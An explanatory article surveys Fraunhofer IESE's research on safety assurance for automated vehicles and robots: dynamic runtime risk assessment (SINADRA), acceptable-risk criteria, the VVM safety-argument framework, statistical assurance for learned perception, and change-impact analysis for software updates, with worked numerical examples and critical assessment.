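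Fraunhofer IESE evaluated the concept in an example simulation, where the robots' average speed rose. The institute predicts that robots will spend 20% less time moving when people and robots go in similar directions. Over the same distance, this corresponds to a 25% higher average speed. These scenarios are probably among the most favourable, since a person walking ahead of a robot in the same direction seldom turns into its path. The figures are therefore a poor guide to performance at a busy junction between shelves.

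In a later project with Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE used SINADRA for an autonomous shuttle and a bus rapid transit system at pedestrian crossings. The original worst-case assumption was that a pedestrian could suddenly move as fast as an Olympic champion. For a pedestrian moving at 10 metres per second, the shuttle formula from the first section gives a negative speed, so the shuttle could not pass a person 2 metres from its path. With the dynamic estimate, the system no longer has to wait every time it meets a pedestrian at a crossing. The partners tested it in simulation and on a real system in a closed test area in Japan. This is the most realistic trial of SINADRA in this line of work, though few of the unexpected events that happen on a public street occur in a closed area.

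*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (Ulmen, Wellstein and colleagues, 2023, with Reich as the last author) connects SINADRA to the software that steers and brakes the car. This software uses model predictive control, which means that it repeatedly plans the next few seconds, carries out the first step and plans again. Each plan must respect chance constraints, which are limits that have to hold with a chosen probability. A Bayesian network classifies the likely behaviour of a nearby road user, and the controller uses the result in these constraints.

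The gain is easy to see in a simplified case. Suppose the controller predicts the gap to the next car as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and must keep a gap of at least d with 99% probability. Its plan then has to satisfy

μ − 2.33σ ≥ d.

If knowledge about the other driver reduces σ from 3 metres to 1.5, the extra buffer shrinks from 7 metres to 3.5.

When the car violates a constraint despite the plan, an emergency braking assistant takes over. Ulmen and colleagues report that the combination drove less conservatively and caused no additional safety violations. Because the assistant is meant to catch the controller's failures, this result applies to the whole system and does not show that the Bayesian network's probabilities were right. The manufacturer, or possibly even the customer, could adjust the probability that the assistant has to intervene.

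### How much risk is acceptable

Letting customers adjust this setting raises the question of who decides how much risk is acceptable. Peter Liggesmeyer, Rasmus Adler and Richard Hawkins of the University of York organised a workshop on the subject. Its announcement, DATE's *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, states that assessing risk at runtime "implies moral decision making".

For driver assistance, the industry could avoid putting a number on acceptable risk. The human driver could overrule the system, so the driver's own abilities served as the reference. A vehicle that drives itself has no such reference, and EU rules require its manufacturer to define acceptance criteria. Reich is a co-author of *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024), a TU Braunschweig paper that also has co-authors from Bosch and ZF. The paper argues that ISO 26262 gives little help in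 defining these criteria. The standard does not state the acceptable risk behind its integrity levels or how much each safety measure has to reduce the risk.

They trace the problem to the integrity level itself, which merges two things that the older general standard IEC 61508 keeps apart: how much a safety function lowers the risk when it works, and how probable it is that it works. A simple formula shows why the difference matters. If the initial risk is R₀, the function removes a share r of it when it works, and it works with probability p, the remaining risk is

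R = R₀(1 − pr).

A speed limiter that removes 90% of the risk when it works, and works 99% of the time, leaves 10.9% of the risk. A limiter that never fails but removes only half the risk leaves 50%, and because that remaining risk comes from its design, making it more reliable would not help.

The Risk Management Core is a process for making such quantities explicit. Salem and colleagues derived 13 requirements from existing standards. Engineers have to, for example, identify each hazardous event, estimate the severity and probability of the harm, state the acceptable level of risk, and assess how much each measure contributes to reaching it. The researchers also provide a common vocabulary for these concepts and apply the process to one example scenario, specifying safe behaviour for an automated vehicle. They deliberately leave the acceptable level of risk to negotiation in society. A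 dynamic risk monitor needs that level too, so that the vehicle has a limit to compare its risk estimate with.

### The argument for moving the judgement

Reich and his colleagues justify their programme with an argument that can be set out like this:

- Worst-case assumptions at design time cost performance.
- A machine can find out during operation some of what its designers could not know.
- Engineers can show that the machine's own judgement is good enough.
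- Therefore, part of the safety judgement should move into operation.

There is good evidence that worst-case assumptions reduce performance, some of it from outside Fraunhofer. Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans*, expect fixed safety zones to become even more inefficient as robots become more common and human workers fewer. Caution can also reduce safety. Wolf describes an off-road vehicle that brakes for an obstacle while climbing a slope, loses its grip and is in danger of rolling over. Hitting the obstacle might do less harm. A broad measurement of how much performance a dynamic method recovers is still missing, since the 20% figure for warehouse robots is a prediction for one type of scenario.

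During operation, a machine can measure a temperature or a radio delay directly, but it can only estimate a pedestrian's intention, and only if it has detected the pedestrian. In the architecture of Schneider and colleagues, the driving software and the risk assessment rely on the same perception. If the camera software misses a child, the driving software doesn't brake and the risk monitor reports a low risk. Wolf, who works in Reich's department, lists this dependence on uncertain perception as one of the open problems with SINADRA's approach.

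IESE's main answer is to measure the uncertainty of the perception software and treat the risk as high when uncertainty is high. But Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the measured uncertainty is often so high that the vehicle would react too frequently, losing much of the performance that the method is supposed to recover. They suggest combining measurements over time. The white paper on off-road machines also proposes that the system predict what it should see next. If a person disappears from the data without explanation, the machine should treat its perception as unreliable, and if such mismatches continue, it should enter a safe state.

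The hardest premise to defend is that engineers can show that the machine assesses risk well enough. Using a Bayesian network helps because experts can inspect the causes it contains and challenge each probability. *LADRI* (2024) presents a related indicator that predicts risk with machine learning, which is harder to review in this way. Haupt (2025), in *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, used predefined safety rules and a formal model of the domain, and tried them on simulated motorway scenarios.

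A network that experts can read may still contain wrong numbers. Marc Wellstein, Reich's co-author, used machine learning to build a network that predicts lane changes from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. Such recordings contain many lane changes because these are common, but dangerous events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the car in front brakes hard in fewer than one in a million situations of a certain kind, engineers would have to observe about three million such situations without any hard braking. They would have to do this for every kind of situation in which the vehicle will rely on a probability that low.

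The layered design is meant to reduce this burden, since the conventional last layer is responsible for safety. This works only if that layer can still prevent the accident when the risk estimate is wrong. But the shuttle that mistakes a running child for a strolling adult passes at 18 km/h, and even with emergency brakes twice as strong as its normal ones, it would still be moving at about 10 km/h when the child reached its path. To always prevent this, the last layer would have to bring back a worst-case speed limit. To avoid that limit, engineers have to assure the risk estimate itself.

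Reich's colleague Adler wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* (2020) that it was unclear how anyone could certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks. In 2023, he told Fraunhofer that the method worked very well in warehouses and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts, but that his team was still adapting it to complex traffic. Schneider and colleagues list two problems that remain unsolved even with perfect perception: identifying all the factors that affect risk, and combining them into a criterion that separates safe situations from unsafe ones over both the next second and the next minute.

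## Safety arguments for automated driving, machine learning and software updates

VVM, the German project on proving the safety of driverless cars in city traffic, was originally going to include more of IESE's work on dynamic risk management. Nuffer, Rauschenbach and colleagues report in *VVM*, Fraunhofer's final account of the project, that the partners realised in the second half of 2020 that they needed one safety argument for the whole project, which nobody had planned. IESE led this work, using effort set aside for dynamic risk management. Reich coordinated the argument, moving from software that assesses risk on the road to the case that a manufacturer presents to an authority.

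In Fraunhofer IESE's *Joint project on verification and validation methods completed*, Reich said that anyone who wants approval for a highly automated vehicle has to explain to bodies such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority why the system deals adequately with unacceptable risks.

### The VVM argument

The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's standards define safety. It concedes that some risk will remain. The project's position paper, VV Methods (2024), which Reich edited with nine others, divides the argument into four parts:

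- The product argument claims that the vehicle itself behaves safely enough.
- The process argument claims that the developers used adequate processes, methods and tools.
- The confidence argument gives reasons to trust the product and process arguments.
- A "dialectic" part states possible counterarguments and refutes them.

A counterargument might be that the simulator shows rain too faintly, so camera tests in simulated rain prove little. The manufacturer could answer it by comparing simulated images with recordings of real rain.

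For the product argument, the partners reduce the endless variety of city traffic to a finite set of "core scenarios", which engineers use for hazard analysis, design and testing. This only works if the set covers what matters. *Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, 2021) therefore presents one sub-claim that the developers have identified and analysed the relevant "criticality phenomena", factors that combine into dangerous rare cases, as a parked van and a low sun might. The Risk Management Core, the process for comparing estimated with acceptable risk, supplies the reasoning that the remaining risk is low enough.

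The argument also compares what society and the law require of the vehicle, what the engineers specified, and what the vehicle does on real roads. If the law requires a car to yield to someone pushing a bicycle over a crossing but the specification mentions only pedestrians and riders, the car can pass every test against its specification and still be unsafe.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation and must be confirmed by a smaller number of tests on proving grounds and public roads. The argument therefore needs separate support for the claim that the test tools are credible. The evidence also includes safety analyses and traffic recordings. Fraunhofer researchers filmed three sites in Dresden with thermal cameras and obtained 1,691 hours of usable video, from which software extracted the paths and speeds of road users.

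The partners produced a pattern in the Goal Structuring Notation that companies can use as a starting point and have to fill with their own evidence. According to the paper, methods are still missing for combining the risks of many scenarios into one estimate for all the vehicle's operating conditions, and testing every combination of critical factors would exceed any realistic budget. VV Methods therefore overstates the result when it says the approach makes it possible "to convincingly prove the safety" of an automated driving system. The framework is useful because it sets out what a manufacturer has to show, but a completed safety case for a real vehicle would be a much harder test of it.

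### Later use and criticism

In *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), Loba, Salem and colleagues used the framework for driverless trucks that travel between logistics centres. They based their argument mainly on *Assurance Argumentation Framework*, a presentation Reich gave at VVM's final event in Stuttgart in 2023. They object that his framework and two others do not make clear why the argument is structured as it is. Without written requirements for the structure, a reviewer cannot check whether a branch is missing.

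They collected ten such requirements, eight from the literature and two from their own experience with the people who write and assess these arguments. To meet these requirements, they added a part to the VVM framework that explains the system, its operating conditions and the company's terminology to outside assessors, because developers tend to leave such knowledge unstated. Another new part describes how the company looked for weaknesses in its own argument, for example through independent reviews. This part overlaps with VVM's confidence and counterargument parts but gives the assessor one place to look. They also separated compliance with laws, which is compulsory, from compliance with standards, which a company first has to select.

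Perhaps the most important change is that Loba and colleagues distinguish criteria for acceptable risk across the vehicle's overall record from criteria for individual scenarios. A truck that seldom encounters road workers could have a very low accident rate per kilometre and still be unacceptably dangerous to them.

The truck project shows that people can build on the framework outside city traffic. It isn't a fully independent endorsement, because TU Braunschweig, where most of these researchers work, was a VVM partner and Salem co-edited the position paper. But the co-authors also include staff of the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, who would have to write or assess such arguments in practice.

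In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), the Braunschweig group examines how a safety argument changes over time. Its example is a truck that must not operate in heavy snow. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its permitted conditions. The template had two supporting claims, that the truck classifies the conditions correctly and that it recognises when they are no longer permitted. It lacked a claim that the truck then responds, for example by stopping in a safe place. The researchers added this claim and said that such a gap is a reason to correct the template too.

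After release, the manufacturer would monitor figures such as how often the truck fails to detect snowfall. If the rate exceeds its limit, the limit may have been badly chosen, or the risk may be higher than the argument assumes. In that case, the manufacturer has to change the sensors or narrow the permitted conditions, and revise the argument to match.

### Test results for learned components

It is hard to compare the specified and actual behaviour of a component that learns from data, because nobody has written down in full what it should do. Reich worked on this problem with Michael Kläs and Rasmus Adler. Their paper *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases for Safety-Critical AI* (Kläs, Adler and colleagues) splits the safety case for an AI component early on into two main claims, that the component meets a numerical target for dangerous failures and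 that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Without the second claim, a developer with an easy target could stop improving a component that it could cheaply make much safer.

Safety standards do not set failure probabilities for software, because software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) reply that a learned component very probably contains undiscovered faults, and that statistical methods can estimate how often real inputs will trigger them.

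Their example is software that looks for stop signs in camera images from German roads. It must not overlook a sign without warning in more than 0.2% of cases, and the engineers want to be 99.99% confident of this. If they test it with 100,000 images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149. This limit is lower than the 200 misses that a 0.2% rate would give because the test set might happen to be easy. The calculation assumes that the images are representative and independent. Engineers learn far less from a hundred frames of the same sign, filmed during one approach, than from images of a hundred different signs.

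The car may also cross into France or meet a redesigned sign. The tests say nothing about such cases, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the software always fails in them. If s is the share of use outside the tested conditions and t is the highest miss rate compatible with the tests, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most

p = t(1 − s) + s.

With s = 0.05%, t can be at most about 0.15% if p is to stay within 0.2%. A test on the same 100,000 images could then have only about 105 misses. If s reaches 0.2%, even perfect software cannot meet the target. Engineers have to estimate s partly from expert judgement. Because s grows as roads, signs and vehicles change, this kind of safety case expires unless someone renews it.

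Estimates made during operation can help to meet the target, because a miss counts as a safety violation only if the component doesn't warn that it may be wrong. Suppose the software misses 0.5% of signs, but a monitor flags 70% of these misses. The rate of unflagged misses is 0.5% × 0.3, or 0.15%, which is within the limit, ignoring the margin for statistical confidence. The engineers have to prove the 70% flagging rate as rigorously as the 0.5% miss rate. The car also needs a safe response to the warning, such as slowing down.

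### Architectures for uncertain perception

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022), which Reich co-wrote, is about what the rest of the vehicle should do with such a warning. It returns to the safe distance between two vehicles, which is shorter when a slippery road limits the leader's braking. A learned component estimates the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the follower would then drive too close.

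Groß and colleagues compare four designs. An uncertainty supervisor receives one estimate and replaces it with the worst-case value if the uncertainty is above a fixed limit. A safety margin selector receives the uncertainty for every possible value and chooses one that is cautious enough. Both have an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation.

In an invented case that illustrates the difference, the component estimates a coefficient of 0.6, with a 1% chance that this is too low. The chance is 0.1% for 0.7, and the highest possible value is 1.0. The engineers accept a 0.1% chance, but the adaptive designs allow 1% at 5 m/s (18 km/h), where a collision would do less harm. The table uses the platoon's distance formula and invented values, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds.

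| Design | Coefficient and distance at 22 m/s | Coefficient and distance at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty supervisor | 1.0; 37.1 m | 1.0; 4.4 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 1.0; 37.1 m | 0.6; 3.5 m |
| Safety margin selector | 0.7; 26.5 m | 0.7; 3.8 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 0.7; 26.5 m | 0.6; 3.5 m |

At the higher speed, the supervisor discards a fairly good estimate, while the selector adds a margin to it and saves more than 10 metres. But the selector requires much more of the component, because every point of the uncertainty distribution has to be trustworthy.

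Groß and colleagues simulated the designs with randomly varied weather and behaviour. They concluded that accepting more uncertainty in less risky situations improves performance. How much a real vehicle would gain depends on how well a real component estimates friction. They also note that ISO 26262 forbids engineers to divide situations so finely that each appears rare enough for a lower integrity level. If several quantities are uncertain, engineers have to divide the accepted uncertainty among them, which makes each estimate more cautious. Alternatively, they can calculate the combined uncertainty of the distance and apply the limit on accepted uncertainty to that.

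*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) applies the designs to aviation. It treats two of them as variants of "value overriding", in which safe values replace data that are too uncertain, and notes that this adds requirements that are not obvious from the original paper. One difficulty is that a safe value does not always exist. Friction has a plausible maximum, but there is no equivalent when software is unsure whether there is a stop sign. If it always assumed a sign, the car would brake without reason in moving traffic.

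### Causes of failure

Engineers cannot tell from a failure rate what to change. In VVM, IESE and its sister institute LBF therefore extended fault trees to cover weaknesses of sensors as well as defects. In one example, a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at a crossing because glare and a deteriorated lens together spoil the camera image, although neither would do so alone. A program converts the tree into a Bayesian network. Nuffer and colleagues concede that the network's probabilities were initially order-of-magnitude estimates, and they hope for data from the whole industry.

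In 2025, Reich published a paper on causal Bayesian networks with Roman Gansch of Bosch, Christian Neurohr of the research institute OFFIS, and Putze and Koopmann. The arrows in a causal network stand for causes, while those in an ordinary Bayesian network need only show which variables are statistically related. Engineers can therefore also use a causal network to calculate what would happen if they changed something.

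Suppose it rains 20% of the time, and a camera misses 1% of pedestrians in rain and 0.1% in dry weather. The wipers are on for 90% of the rainy time and 5% of the dry time. The camera will then miss 0.84% of pedestrians when the wipers are on and 0.12% when they are off. If the rain alone causes the misses, disabling the wipers leaves the overall rate at 0.28% (in reality it would probably get worse), but an engineer who knows only the rates with the wipers on and off might blame the wipers. The causal network gives the right answer only if the engineers have drawn its arrows correctly, which they often cannot confirm from the recorded data alone.

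### Software updates

Each of these arguments applies to a single version of a vehicle. VV Methods already warned that repeating every safety check after every update would make automated vehicles uneconomic. In the December 2026 idw release on the Mod2SDV project, Reich likewise said that a software update should not require engineers to recreate the whole safety verification, and that the project aims to identify as automatically as possible what needs checking again.

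The method for this is change-impact analysis. It follows the links from a changed component to the claims and evidence that depend on it, so it needs machine-readable records such as DDIs. Suppose that the maker of the shuttle bus installs better software for detecting people:

| Evidence | Depends on | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people detected | Detection software | Test again |
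| Reaction time of 0.3 seconds | Detection software, processor, brake controller | Measure again |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | Brakes, brake controller | Keep |
| Doors stay locked while moving | Door software, speed signal | Keep |

If the better software is slower and raises the reaction time to 0.5 seconds, the formula from the first section lowers the permissible speed near a running child from 1.1 to 0.5 metres per second. An engineer who tested only the detection rate would miss this.

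Now suppose the door software runs on the same processor and the heavier load delays its signals. The model doesn't link the two, so the analysis keeps the evidence for the doors even though it is no longer valid. Reused evidence is only as reliable as the model of dependencies, and it is easy to leave shared processors, memory and power supplies out of that model.

Small error rates also add up. If the analysis overlooks affected evidence in 1% of updates, a car updated monthly has a 70% chance of at least one such oversight in ten years. Reich's position is still reasonable, because the alternative is probably fewer updates, including fewer that fix dangerous faults. But it would be safer to combine the analysis with full checks at longer intervals and with monitoring in the field, as Loba and colleagues propose.

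### Safety cases at the speed of AI

Reich's other public statement of 2026 appeared in the October idw release on AI4SDV. He argued that if AI makes vehicle software development much faster, "the safety case, validation, and compliance must keep pace at the same speed". Otherwise, the finished software would wait months for its safety case. He added that AI-supported development also has to be trustworthy and practical for industry.

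The project's long-term goal is for AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks. Another goal is to cut the number of errors in the first complete versions of vehicle functions by more than 30%. The partners published these targets at the start of the project, and there are no results yet. The 80% figure could also cover very different outcomes, since AI can support a task by drafting a whole fault tree or by only correcting its spelling.

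IESE is investigating how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards, assist with change-impact analysis and link safety cases across documents. It is also studying how engineers can review and correct the AI's output, which may determine how much time AI can save. If a safety case takes 100 hours to write and 40 to review, and AI cuts the writing to 10 hours, the total falls from 140 hours to 50. The whole job is then 2.8 times as fast, although the writing is ten times as fast, and any further gain has to come mostly from the review. A company in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the review, which is the step that catches the AI's mistakes.

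Review is also harder if the same AI has written both the software and the safety case. If it has misread a requirement, the code, the tests and the argument may all contain the same misreading and so be consistent with one another. Loba and colleagues describe a related danger that predates AI. Engineers who collect the evidence first and write the argument afterwards tend to build the argument around whatever evidence they have, a bias that has already contributed to severe aviation accidents. An AI that assembles a safety case from a company's existing documents works in that order by default. A reviewer would therefore have to look for missing claims, such as the one about what the truck does in the snow, as well as check the claims that are there.
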